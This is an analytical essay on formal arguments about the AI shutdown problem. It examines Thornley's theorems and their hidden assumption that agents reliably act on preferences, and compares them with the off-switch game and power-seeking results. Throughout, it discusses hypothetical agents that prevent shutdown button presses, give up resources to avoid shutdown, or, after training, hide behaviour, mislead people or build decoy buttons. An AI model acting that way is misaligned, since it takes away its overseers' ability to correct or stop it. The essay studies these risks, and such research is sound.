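# The assumption that agents reliably choose what they prefer, and its role in arguments about AI shutdown

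## The assumption and the shutdown argument it belongs to

The shutdown problem in AI safety is how to design an artificial agent that does useful work and that people can still turn off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

These demands are narrower than the "corrigibility" they derive from, which Nate Soares and colleagues described in 2015. Thorstad (2026) compares the two in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible agent also refrains from deceiving its programmers, tends to repair its safety measures when they break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Thornley omits these further requirements and keeps only the ones about the shutdown button. Other work has adopted his version.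 *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), for example, lists the same three demands in slightly different words.

Some AI systems pose no shutdown problem. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, does not know that people could shut it down and could not stop them if it did. The problem arises when an agent has a goal, knows about its off-switch, and can interfere with it, because an agent can achieve many goals better if it keeps running. An agent with no goals would be simple to switch off, but developers want competent agents and would have little reason to build one without goals.

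Thornley turns this worry into three theorems. The First Theorem states that an agent whose preferences and planning meet six conditions will reliably try to prevent its button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause the pressing if it prefers the opposite outcome. The claim that the agent does this reliably depends on a further assumption, not among the six conditions, about how preference relates to choice.

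### Trajectories, lotteries and preferences

In Thornley's framework, time moves in steps. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action, and together these determine the probability of each next state. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, roughly one possible life of the agent. For a commuter, a trajectory might be a day in which she takes the eight o'clock bus, sits behind an accident for an hour, misses her meeting and goes home early.

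She cannot choose a day in that much detail. Choosing the bus gives her a lottery, which is a probability distribution over trajectories, say a nine-in-ten chance of an ordinary day and a one-in-ten chance of the accident. The probabilities are her own beliefs, so if the timetable changed last week and nobody told her, her lottery still reflects the old one. Thornley treats artificial agents the same way, but he uses talk of their beliefs and preferences as shorthand. He needs only that we can model the agent *as if* it had them. The option set is whatever is available at a given choice, so the commuter's is smaller on the day of a bus strike.

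Thornley treats weak preference as the basic relation between lotteries and leaves it undefined. Roughly, an agent weakly prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y. The other relations depend on whether weak preference holds in one direction, in both or in neither.

| X at least as high as Y? | Y at least as high as X? | Relation | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for X | X is mint ice cream with chocolate chips, Y is plain mint |
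| No | Yes | Strict preference for Y | X is an envelope with two dollars in it, Y an envelope with three |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference | Two envelopes with three dollar bills in each |
| No | No | Preferential gap | X is a career as an accountant, Y a career as a clown |

Indifference and preferential gaps can look alike from outside because the agent has no strict preference in either case. In a companion piece, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, Thornley uses the matching envelopes and the two careers to distinguish them. If one envelope gets a fourth dollar, everyone prefers that envelope. But if the accountant's salary rises by a dollar, a person torn between accounting and clowning will probably stay torn. A lack of preference that survives a small improvement or worsening of one option is a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences.

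The remaining terms describe choice. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, explains them with an example of three days at an ice cream counter. On Monday the choice is between pistachio and plain mint, and he might pick either. His choice is stochastic, meaning that more than one option has a positive probability. On Tuesday the choice is between pistachio and mint choc chip, and he might again pick either. On Wednesday the choice is between plain mint and mint choc chip, and he takes mint choc chip, as he would every time he faced that pair. That choice is deterministic, meaning that one option has probability 1. (The three days also reveal a preferential gap, because the chips improved the mint but he still might pick pistachio over it.) Both words describe a choice disposition, which is what the agent would do if it faced the same options again, so a single purchase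 of mint choc chip is consistent with either.

### The wording of the assumption and its place in the proof

The assumption appears in one sentence in section 5 of the 2024 paper, in the account of the framework. The same sentence is in section 4 of Thornley's preprint. Thornley assumes that if an agent in a state s "strictly disprefers some action y available in s to some other action" also available there, the agent "will deterministically (and hence reliably) not choose y in s". In symbols, if x ≻ y for some available action x, then the probability that the agent chooses y is 0.

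The statement of the First Theorem lists six named conditions. The assumption that agents reliably choose what they prefer is not among them and has no name. The proof sketch in the main text relies on it without mentioning it, moving from "prefers Prevent" to "chooses Prevent". (Prevent is trying to stop the button from being pressed, Cause is trying to get it pressed, and Leave is leaving it alone.) Only the full proof in the appendix mentions the assumption explicitly. Section A3 first shows that an agent that prefers the unpressed outcome also prefers Prevent to both Leave and Cause. It then uses "our assumption linking preferences and choice-dispositions" to conclude that the agent deterministically chooses Prevent. Section A4 uses the same assumption to get from preferring Cause to choosing it.

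The assumption's placement outside the six conditions matters because of how Thornley wants people to use the theorem. He writes that to be sure an agent won't manipulate its button, we must be sure that it violates at least one of the conditions, so researchers should go through them one by one and ask which a useful agent could do without. But an agent could also satisfy all six and fail to act on its preferences, and researchers who only checked the conditions would not discover that possibility. The assumption is easy to miss. In a critical and fairly detailed discussion of the theorem, Thorstad counts six assumptions and leaves this one out, but he still states the conclusion as a claim about what the agent will reliably choose.

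The word "deterministically" describes the choice, not the preference. In this framework an agent either ranks one action above another or it doesn't, and the ranking has no probability attached. The strength of the preference makes no difference either. Someone who likes tea very slightly better than coffee will, on this assumption, choose coffee with probability 0 when tea is available, just as she would if she loathed coffee. The result of the choice can still be highly uncertain. Even if an agent is certain to choose Prevent, someone may press the button, because Prevent only lowers the probability of a press.

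The assumption also rules options out without determining how the agent chooses among those that remain. When pistachio, plain mint and mint choc chip are all available, the customer chooses plain mint with probability 0 because he prefers one of the others, but the assumption leaves open how often he chooses each of the other two. Ruling options out is enough for the shutdown proof. The agent must choose one of three actions, so if it prefers Prevent to both of the others, the assumption rules those out and the agent chooses Prevent with probability 1. This depends on preferences that don't run in a circle. An agent that preferred a to b, b to c and c to a would have to avoid all three, which is impossible if they are its only actions. Transitivity, one of the six conditions, excludes such circles.

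### Two links, and why the argument needs the one to choice

Just before the linking assumption, Thornley connects preferences over lotteries to preferences over actions. If the agent believes that action x gives lottery X and action y gives lottery Y, then it weakly prefers x to y exactly when it weakly prefers X to Y. This connection is easy to confuse with the linking assumption, and Thornley informally describes the First Theorem as linking agents' actions to their preferences over outcomes, which covers both.

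Suppose the commuter prefers the lottery over possible days that she expects from a taxi to the one she expects from the bus. The link from lotteries to actions then implies that she prefers calling a taxi. But she might still walk to the bus stop out of habit while thinking about the meeting. The link from actions to choice rules that out, and only this second link is the linking assumption.

The link from lotteries to actions allows for people who care about what they do as well as what comes of it, because Thornley's trajectories contain actions as well as states. If the commuter finds taxis extravagant, her distaste can rank a day with a taxi ride lower than an otherwise identical day with a bus ride, since the two days are different trajectories. This link is therefore mostly a matter of how trajectories are described. Habit and inattention can't be included in the same way, because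 they are not further things she cares about, and she can still fail to act on her ranking however much goes into it.

An argument about what an AI system will do needs a premise to cover the possibility that the system doesn't choose what it prefers. The six conditions concern what the agent prefers and how it works out what its actions would lead to, while the conclusion concerns what it does. Thornley presents this as an advance on the theorems of Soares and colleagues. He notes that their theorems show that certain agents often have *incentives* to manipulate the button, whereas his own give conditions under which those incentives lead the agents to act. People don't always act on their incentives or preferences. For example, a man can have every incentive to cancel a gym membership he never uses, prefer cancelling to not cancelling, and still go on paying for years.

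A weaker premise than Thornley's, that agents usually choose what they prefer, would support a weaker conclusion about what they usually do.

### A definition, an empirical claim or a norm

Thornley introduces the assumption with "I will assume" and gives no argument for it there. What would count as an argument for it depends on what kind of claim it is, and it could be any of at least three kinds.

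The link between preference and reliable choice could be true by definition. In the companion piece, Thornley lists four things that a preference for X over Y might involve: dispositions to choose X, to feel happier at the prospect of X, to represent X as more rewarding, and to judge that X is better. He adopts the first and uses "preference" as shorthand for reliable choice. In that usage, an agent that didn't reliably choose X over Y wouldn't count as preferring it, so the link holds by the meaning of the word, at least where there are only two options. The 2024 paper instead takes weak preference as a primitive and adds the link as a separate assumption, which would be odd if the link were a definition.

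Many philosophers use the word "preference" in another sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences treats them as subjective comparative evaluations and mentions choice ranking as a different meaning. In the evaluative sense, agents might not reliably choose what they prefer. The choice of sense also affects which preferences an agent has. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) notes that psychological preference is naturally taken to be incomplete, while revealed preference, which is inferred from choices, is not. Thornley's example of three days at the ice cream counter is an exception of sorts, since it derives a preferential gap from choices alone by allowing them to be stochastic.

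Read as an empirical claim, the linking assumption is that members of some class of agents, such as adult humans or neural networks trained in a certain way, never take an action they rank below another available one. Testing it requires some evidence of the ranking besides the choices themselves. The assumption is also much stronger than related claims, because it requires agents to choose in line with their preferences with probability 1. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), which is about learning people's preferences from their choices, requires only that choices reflect preferences more often than not, and it allows that someone who is almost indifferent may choose differently on different occasions. A person who picked the preferred option 51 times in 100 would meet that standard.

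The last candidate is a norm of rationality, which says that an agent makes a mistake if it takes one action while preferring another available action. Many people would accept this norm, but we can't predict what an agent will do from the norm alone. Even if it would be irrational for the commuter to take the bus, she might still take it. To predict her choice, we also have to assume that she complies with the norm, which is again an empirical claim that needs evidence.

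The same difficulty arises in a related debate. Some writers have predicted that advanced AI will maximise expected utility, arguing that any other policy would leave it open to a series of trades ending in a guaranteed loss. Riley Harris's summary of Adam Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?* lists what this prediction requires, including the factual claim that AI will avoid such exploitation. Bales denies that claim. Pointing out that being exploited is irrational would not settle whether AI will avoid it.

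The norm also fits poorly with Thornley's project. He separates the study of how rational agents behave from what he calls constructive decision theory, the study of how we want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that do. In the 2025 paper, he responds to the objection that a certain way of sticking to plans is irrational by saying that this matters little as long as agents can be trained to do it.

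## What the proof needs and what is left without the assumption

The First Theorem is about an agent in what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state. The agent has three available actions, Prevent, Leave and Cause. They affect only the probability that someone presses its shutdown button at the next step, so the agent gives up nothing by trying to block the button. The agent shuts down immediately if someone presses the button and carries on otherwise.

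Suppose the agent believes that the probability of a press is 0.05 after Prevent, 0.5 after Leave and 0.95 after Cause. Suppose also that it values the unpressed outcome at 10 and the pressed outcome at 0. Prevent is then worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, Leave is worth 5 and Cause is worth 0.5. These utilities are only for illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, or even that it can compare every pair of lotteries. It does require a press to be less likely after Prevent than after Leave, and less likely after Leave than after Cause. Its first half then applies to any agent that prefers the unpressed outcome, however slightly.

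### The six conditions

| Condition | In plain words | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | How the agent ranks two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available. | The agent prefers carrying on to shutting down whether or not Cause is available. |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses this to work out which lottery each action gives. | The agent works out that Prevent gives a 0.05 chance of shutting down and a 0.95 chance of carrying on. |
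| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in what it did in shutdown-influencing states. | Carrying on is worth 10 whether the agent tried to block the button or left it alone. |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between parts of a lottery that the agent is indifferent between makes the lottery no better or worse. | Moving probability from one way of carrying on worth 10 to another worth 10 changes nothing. |
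| Transitivity | If the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z. | Prevent is above Leave and Leave is above Cause, so Prevent is above Cause. |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one. | The agent prefers a 0.95 chance of carrying on to a 0.5 chance. |

Thornley finds no condition whose violation would clearly leave an agent both useful and safe to switch off. An agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead. Better Chances seems to him necessary for acting even minimally sensibly under uncertainty. He thinks developers could perhaps train useful agents to violate Transitivity or Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, but he doesn't see how this would make them safe to switch off. He finds more promise in violating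 Option Set Independence. Stuart Armstrong has proposed giving agents a utility function with a correcting term that keeps them indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed. Such agents would violate this condition, but Thornley notes that they fail to be shutdownable in other ways.

Thorstad disputes Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation in cases where a person has asked the agent to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, who prefers to eat something he finds on a walk but prefers to drop it once Thorstad tells him to. Similarly, an agent that cares about what people want might not be indifferent between following a request and resisting it. Thorstad adds that even an agent that meets the condition could take the request as a sign that carrying on is dangerous. If this lowered the value of the unpressed outcome in the example from 10 to −10, Prevent would be worth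 −9.5, Leave −5 and Cause −0.5, so the agent would prefer Cause. If these objections succeed, the agent doesn't prefer Prevent after a request, so it doesn't matter whether it would reliably act on that preference.

### From the conditions to a preference for Prevent

The intuitive argument is that the agent would rather carry on and Prevent makes carrying on more likely, so the agent prefers Prevent. The proof takes longer because trajectories include the agent's own actions. Carrying on after trying to block the button is a different trajectory from carrying on after leaving it alone, so each of the three actions has its own unpressed lottery and its own pressed lottery. Better Chances compares different mixtures of the same two lotteries, so it doesn't directly apply to Prevent and Leave, which are mixtures of different ones.

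Thornley therefore first shows that these differences don't matter to the agent. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation implies that the agent is indifferent between each trajectory that follows Prevent and the matching trajectory that follows Leave or Cause. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries extends this from single trajectories to lotteries, so the agent is indifferent among the three unpressed lotteries and among the three pressed ones. In the example, all three unpressed lotteries are worth 10 and all three pressed lotteries are worth 0.

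Transitivity then implies that if the agent prefers carrying on to shutting down after any one of Prevent, Leave and Cause, it has the same preference after the other two.

The next step uses a lottery that none of the agent's actions would give it. Suppose the agent leaves the button alone but the probability of a press is 0.05 anyway. By Better Chances, the agent prefers this imaginary lottery to the one it gets from Leave, where the probability is 0.5, because both are mixtures of the same two lotteries. The agent is also indifferent between the imaginary lottery and the one it gets from Prevent, because they have the same probability of a press and differ only in what the agent did to the button. So by Transitivity it prefers Prevent's lottery to Leave's. The imaginary lottery and Prevent's are each worth 9.5, and Leave's is worth 5. Thornley can compare real and imaginary lotteries in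 this way because, by Option Set Independence, the ranking of two lotteries doesn't depend on which lotteries the agent can get.

The same argument with Cause in place of Leave shows that the agent prefers Prevent's lottery to Cause's. Finally, by Backward Induction, the agent regards its three actions as giving these three lotteries, so it prefers the action Prevent to both Leave and Cause.

The proof needs Better Chances to imply a strict preference. Thorstad restates the condition as Monotonicity, using only weak preference. Under Monotonicity, if an agent ranks X at least as high as Y, it ranks a higher chance of X at least as high as a lower one. This is too weak for the proof, because an agent can satisfy it while ranking certainly carrying on at the top, certainly shutting down at the bottom, and all the mixtures in between as equally good. Such an agent is indifferent between a 0.95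 chance of carrying on and a 0.5 chance. The linking assumption would then exclude nothing, because it only excludes actions that the agent strictly disprefers.

### From a preference for Prevent to choosing it

The six conditions imply only that the agent prefers Prevent. But the theorem's conclusion is that the agent is "shutdown-averse", which Thornley defines to mean that it would deterministically choose Prevent.

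Thornley closes the gap with the linking assumption. The proof must apply it twice, once to exclude Leave and once to exclude Cause, which leaves only Prevent. If the agent instead prefers the pressed outcome, the same reasoning excludes Prevent and Leave, so the agent chooses Cause.

Better Chances works in both directions, so an agent with no preference between carrying on and shutting down has no preference among the three actions either. The linking assumption then excludes none of them, and the agent might still choose Prevent some of the time.

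Some writers use terms that separate ranking from choice. In the discussion of the Alignment Forum post *Invulnerable incomplete preferences*, an option is "permissible" if it belongs to the agent's choice set and "mandatory" if it is the only member. Both words are shorthand for rankings. In these terms, the six conditions make Prevent mandatory for an agent that wants to carry on, but this is a fact about the agent's ranking, not about what it will choose. One participant wrote that for corrigibility he cares about how agents actually behave, not about which plans are permissible beforehand.

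### An agent that meets the six conditions and leaves the button alone

An agent can satisfy all six conditions, prefer Prevent, and still choose something else. Thornley's paper doesn't describe such an agent, but one is easy to construct. The agent from the example ranks lotteries by their expected utility, and we can add that it always chooses Leave in shutdown-influencing states.

This agent meets all six conditions. Each lottery's expected utility stays the same whatever other options are available, so the agent satisfies Option Set Independence. Its preferences are transitive because it ranks lotteries by their expected utilities. Those utilities depend on whether someone presses the button, not on what the agent did to it. Moving probability between things of equal value leaves a lottery's expected utility unchanged, and a higher chance of the better thing raises it. The agent also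 correctly predicts that it will shut down after a press and carry on otherwise. It therefore prefers Prevent, with an expected utility of 9.5, to Leave, with 5, but it chooses Leave every time, so the theorem's conclusion is false for this agent.

An agent that always leaves its button alone can still meet Thornley's Backward Induction condition. The condition requires the agent to predict what it *would* choose at the next step, and this agent can predict that it would leave the button alone. Decision theorists often understand backward induction to include the idea that the agent will choose whatever it prefers at later steps, but Thornley's condition doesn't include this.

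Without the linking assumption, the six conditions are compatible with any probability of choosing Prevent, from 0 to 1. The agent could choose Leave every time, choose Cause every time, or choose by rolling a die.

For the countermodel to work, preference has to be more than a summary of behaviour. Suppose engineers build a system from a planner that scores actions and a separate rule that replaces any action aimed at the shutdown button with Leave. The planner gives Prevent 9.5 and the system does Leave. If the planner's scores are the system's preferences, the system is a countermodel. If its preferences are whatever it reliably chooses, as Thornley defines them in his companion piece, it doesn't prefer Prevent at all and the theorem never applied to it. (The companion piece defines preference by choices between two options. So the definition excludes the countermodel only if the system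 would also fail to reliably choose Prevent when Leave was the only alternative.)

The countermodel also raises the limit on how confident we can be that an agent won't try to manipulate its button. In a footnote, Thornley limits this confidence to the probability we assign to the agent violating one or more of the theorems' conditions. By this rule, an engineer who is 90 percent sure that an agent meets all the conditions can be at most 10 percent confident that it won't try to manipulate the button. But if she also thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an agent that meets them fails to act on its preferences, the limit rises to 37 percent, which is 10 percent plus 30 percent of the remaining 90.

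The gap in the proof is real, but it doesn't give developers an easy way to make agents safe. To use it, they would have to train an agent that acts on its preferences in its ordinary work, so that it is useful, but not when it can influence its own shutdown. Training would presumably reward the agent for leaving the button alone, and Thornley's worry about training an aversion to button manipulation would apply too. He points out that an agent trained not to block a person's way to the button might still hide behaviour that people would dislike, mislead them about whether to press, or create a decoy button. An agent trained to ignore its preference for Prevent could likewise have learned to ignore it only in the few situations covered in training. Its behaviour in training also wouldn't show whether it ignored the preference or had lost it.

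### How much weaker the assumption could be

The linking assumption covers every state and every dispreferred action, and it sets the probability of choosing such an action to exactly 0. The First Theorem needs less than this in all three respects. Thornley doesn't work out the weaker versions, but doing so takes only a little arithmetic.

The assumption only has to hold in shutdown-influencing states. An agent could choose unreliably everywhere else, such as between two research papers to read or two routes across a room, and still satisfy the theorem's conclusion.

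The linking assumption excludes every dispreferred action, but the proof would also work with the weaker assumption that if the agent prefers one available action to all the others, it chooses that action. When Thornley's ice cream customer can choose from all three flavours, the linking assumption excludes plain mint, but the weaker assumption implies nothing, because he doesn't prefer any one flavour to both of the others. In a shutdown-influencing state, though, an agent that wants to carry on does prefer one action to both of the others, so the weaker assumption gives the same result.

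The probability doesn't have to be 0 either. Suppose the agent chooses each dispreferred action with probability at most e. Leave and Cause together then have probability at most 2e, so Prevent has probability at least 1 − 2e. If e is 0.01, the agent chooses Prevent at least 98 percent of the time. Such an agent might not count as shutdown-averse, because Thornley's definition requires deterministic choice, but most people would find it about as worrying.

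The probability of a press changes gradually too. If the agent's beliefs are accurate and it always chooses Prevent, that probability is 0.05. If it chooses Leave and Cause each with probability e, it rises to 0.05 + 1.35e, which is 0.0635 when e is 0.01 and 0.185 when e is 0.1. Both are far below 0.5, the probability of a press if the agent left the button alone.

Much weaker versions of the assumption imply less. If we know only that the agent chooses each dispreferred action less than half the time, it could choose Leave 49 percent of the time, Cause 49 percent and Prevent only 2 percent. If we know instead that the agent is more likely to choose actions it ranks higher, as in many models of noisy choice, then Prevent is the most likely action, but its probability could be barely above a third.

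Even a low probability of choosing Prevent could matter if the agent had many chances to act. An agent with a 10 percent chance of choosing Prevent on each occasion, independently of the others, would have about an 88 percent chance of choosing it at least once in 20 occasions. So an agent can be far from satisfying the linking assumption and still be dangerous.

The assumption looks most demanding when the actions differ very little. Suppose the probability of a press is 0.5 after Leave and 0.499 after Prevent. Leave is then worth 5 and Prevent 5.01, and the theorem still implies that the agent chooses Prevent every time. It might be more realistic to assume that agents act reliably on large differences and less reliably on small ones. But that version would need a measure of preference strength, and Thornley's framework only includes which of two lotteries the agent ranks higher.

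### When no agent could satisfy the assumption

The linking assumption rules out an action whenever the agent prefers another available action to it, so the assumption can hold only if at least one available action is not ruled out. With finitely many actions and transitive preferences, there is always such an action, because an agent that kept moving to an action it preferred would eventually run out of actions. If the agent's preferences among the available actions run in a circle, every action is ruled out.

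Allowing a small probability of error doesn't help much with circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and chooses each dispreferred action with probability at most e. Each of the three actions is dispreferred to another, so their probabilities add up to at most 3e. They have to add up to 1, so no agent can satisfy even this weaker assumption unless e is at least a third.

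Options that improve without end cause the same problem even when preferences are transitive. Suppose Prevent comes in degrees. The agent can reinforce its defences any number of times without giving anything up, and after n reinforcements the probability of a press is 0.05 divided by n. One reinforcement is worth 9.5, two are worth 9.75, ten are worth 9.95, and the values get closer to 10 without reaching it. Whatever number the agent picks, it would prefer a higher one. So the linking assumption excludes every number of reinforcements, along with Leave and Cause, and the agent can't do anything. A small probability of error does help here, because an agent allowed to choose each dispreferred action with probability 0.01 could spread its choice evenly over a hundred different numbers of reinforcements.

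This doesn't undermine the First Theorem, because a shutdown-influencing state has exactly three actions. But it does mean that the linking assumption can't be true of every agent in every situation. The weaker assumption, that the agent chooses an action if it prefers that action to all the others, can always be satisfied, because at most one action can be preferred to all the others. Where there is no such action, the assumption doesn't apply.

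### The Second and Third Theorems

The First Theorem describes what an agent does if it has a preference about its button. In the Second Theorem, Thornley argues that useful agents will often have such a preference. This theorem keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, the condition that the agent has no preferential gaps. If such an agent lacks a preference between two lotteries, it must be indifferent between them, so if it prefers a third lottery to one of them, it also prefers that lottery to the other.

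Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. It has six possible short trajectories, one for each number of facts from 0 to 5, and six long ones with the same numbers. Within each group it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs, because it can't be indifferent between one short trajectory and two long ones when it prefers one of the long ones to the other. In at least 30 pairs, then, it prefers either to shut down sooner or to shut down later.

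These are all results about preferences. Thornley also writes that such agents "will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button". That claim relies on the First Theorem, and therefore on the linking assumption. He is more cautious in the companion piece, where he proves a simpler version of the result. He concludes there that the agent would sometimes have incentives to prevent the button from being pressed, and that these "might" stop it from being shutdownable. The caution is a little surprising, since he defines preference as reliable choice in that piece.

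Applying the Second Theorem to useful agents also requires the converse assumption, that agents prefer what they reliably choose. Thornley argues that a fact-discovering agent must prefer more facts to fewer, because otherwise we couldn't rely on it to choose trajectories with more facts. This doesn't follow from the linking assumption, which only takes us from preference to reliable choice. The 2024 paper's stated assumptions allow for an agent that has no preferences about facts but follows a fixed rule of choosing the option with the most facts, and such an agent would be perfectly useful. The definition in the companion piece rules this agent out by making preference and reliable choice equivalent.

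The Third Theorem is about patient agents, which will sometimes accept less now in return for enough later. In the First Theorem's setting, manipulating the button uses no resources, but in practice it would usually take time, energy or computation. Thornley asks whether this would deter an agent. He again assumes Completeness, Transitivity and Option Set Independence. He also assumes that the agent is patient and that it is indifferent between trajectories with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.

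The proof compares a trajectory in which the agent keeps running with one that starts the same way but ends early in a shutdown. By Completeness, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. If it prefers to keep running, it likes even better a version of that trajectory in which it loses a little early on and gains enough later to make up for it. So, by Transitivity, it would rather bear the early loss and keep running than shut down without the loss. If it prefers to shut down, then by a similar argument it would rather shut down than have a small early gain followed by a larger loss. If it is indifferent, both results follow.

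In Thornley's example, an agent prefers discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. It also doesn't care whether it shuts down right after the first step or runs for one more step in which it discovers nothing. So it prefers discovering nothing and then 101 facts to discovering 50 and then shutting down. Thornley describes it as "willing to forgo 50 facts" to prevent the shutdown. More patient agents would give up more facts to prevent it.

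The theorem proves that the agent ranks one trajectory above another, but "willing" suggests more than that. If the agent could choose between only these two trajectories, the linking assumption would imply that it gives up the 50 facts every time. Without the assumption, it might rank the trajectories this way and still take the 50 facts and shut down. The version of the assumption limited to shutdown-influencing states wouldn't help, because the agent's actions in those states require no sacrifice, and here the agent gives something up to influence its shutdown. To read the Third Theorem as a prediction about what agents will give up, we need the assumption to hold in more situations, including ones where the agent has to accept a sure loss now for a benefit later.

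Thornley claims to go beyond Soares and colleagues by specifying when incentives lead to action. This is true of the First Theorem, but only with the linking assumption. In the same footnote, he also claims that his theorems apply to a wider class of agents than expected utility maximisers and that they reveal trade-offs between usefulness and shutdownability. The first of these claims rests on the listed conditions alone, but the trade-offs depend on the linking assumption, because whether an agent is shutdownable depends on what it does. Without the assumption, the Third Theorem still shows that more patient agents would *prefer* to give up more to influence their shutdown.

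## How other formal arguments about shutdown connect preference to choice

Thornley (2024) states the linking assumption explicitly. Most other formal work on shutdown instead describes agents as rational, as maximising expected utility, or as following an optimal policy. An agent that fits any of these descriptions takes its best available action by definition, so the description already includes the assumption. We can test how much an argument depends on the assumption by supposing that the agent is only nearly optimal and checking which conclusions still follow.

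### An agent indifferent to its own shutdown

Soares and colleagues tried to adjust the utility function of an expected utility maximiser so that the agent would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, report that this adjustment can at best make the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe the method as a finely tuned reward that compensates the agent if someone tells it to shut down.

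In the earlier example, carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent gets a compensating reward of 10 when someone presses the button, both outcomes are worth 10, so Prevent, Leave and Cause each have an expected utility of 10. An expected utility maximiser takes an action with the highest expected utility, so it could take any of the three.

If blocking the button uses energy worth 0.01, the tie is broken: Prevent falls to 9.99 and a maximiser never chooses it. But an agent that settles for anything within 0.1 of the best might still choose it. The compensation removes the agent's large incentive to block the button, which leaves only the small energy loss to discourage blocking.

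Indifference would cause other problems even in a perfect maximiser. Carey and Everitt, citing Soares and colleagues, note that an indifferent agent may have no incentive to maintain equipment it uses only during shutdown, to make sure people give it the right instruction, or to avoid building other agents that resist shutdown.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead give the agent a reason to want its off switch. In their game, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but doesn't know how good the action it is considering would be for her. It can take the action without asking, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off.

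Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the next best option, which gives 6 − 2 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, this incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

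The theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* is about the robot's incentives, but the paper introduces it by saying that the robot "will allow itself to be switched off". The second claim follows from the first because the paper assumes that the robot is rational and that a rational agent maximises expected utility. The paper therefore contains the assumption that links preference to choice, although the theorem's statement does not mention it.

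Even a perfectly rational robot might not wait if its incentive to do so is exactly zero. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the result as the robot having an incentive to wait whenever the difference is zero or more. But at zero the robot is indifferent, as when it is certain that the action is good and that the person will allow it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for imperfect choice by the person, but not by the robot. In one version of the game, the probability that she lets the action go ahead rises smoothly with its value to her, so she makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If she makes too many, the robot may do better by not asking. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

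Suppose the person is rational, but the robot chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With values of 6, 2 and 0, it waits about 98 percent of the time and acts without asking about 2 percent of the time. Now suppose the robot is more confident, and thinks there is a 0.99 chance that the action is worth 10 and a 0.01 chance that it is worth −10. Acting without asking is then worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. A rational robot would still wait every time, but this one waits only about 52 percent of the time.

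Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their reasoning holds even if the robot is highly confident, but that its incentive to wait shrinks towards zero as its uncertainty does. The size of the incentive matters if the robot is only nearly optimal, rather than a perfect maximiser. In that case, the theorem is least dependable for confident robots, which are the ones people would most want to be able to stop if they turned out to be wrong.

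### Optimal policies for most reward functions

By contrast, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) argue in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that many agents would avoid shutdown. They work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy specifies an action for each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function. They say that optimal policies "tend to" take an action when that action is optimal for most reward functions.

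Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states and stay there forever: switched off, in room A, or in room B. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 1, 2 and 3 among these states. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them, and the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that maximise their average reward over time. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, and most environments offer many other states where it could end up. In Pac-Man, most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal not to die immediately, even though most of these assignments are nothing like the game's score.

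Turner and colleagues use a reward function in place of preference, and connect it to what the agent does by assuming that the agent's policy is optimal. They use optimal policies to formalise "highly intelligent agents". In their discussion, they conclude that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them". They acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but expect their main conclusions to generalise.

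In the example with two rooms, the result is weaker if the agent is only near-optimal. Suppose it settles for any state whose reward is within 1 of the best. It then has to avoid shutdown only when being switched off has a reward of 1, which happens in two of the six cases, compared with four for an optimal agent. In the other cases, the near-optimal agent may or may not shut down.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that agents be even approximately optimal. They consider ways of making decisions that range from optimal to random, and find that a property they call retargetability is enough. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if, whenever it favours shutdown under one assignment of rewards to states, rearranging those rewards among the states can make it favour carrying on. If each assignment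 under which it favours shutdown has several such rearrangements, and no two of these assignments share a rearrangement, then it favours carrying on under most assignments.

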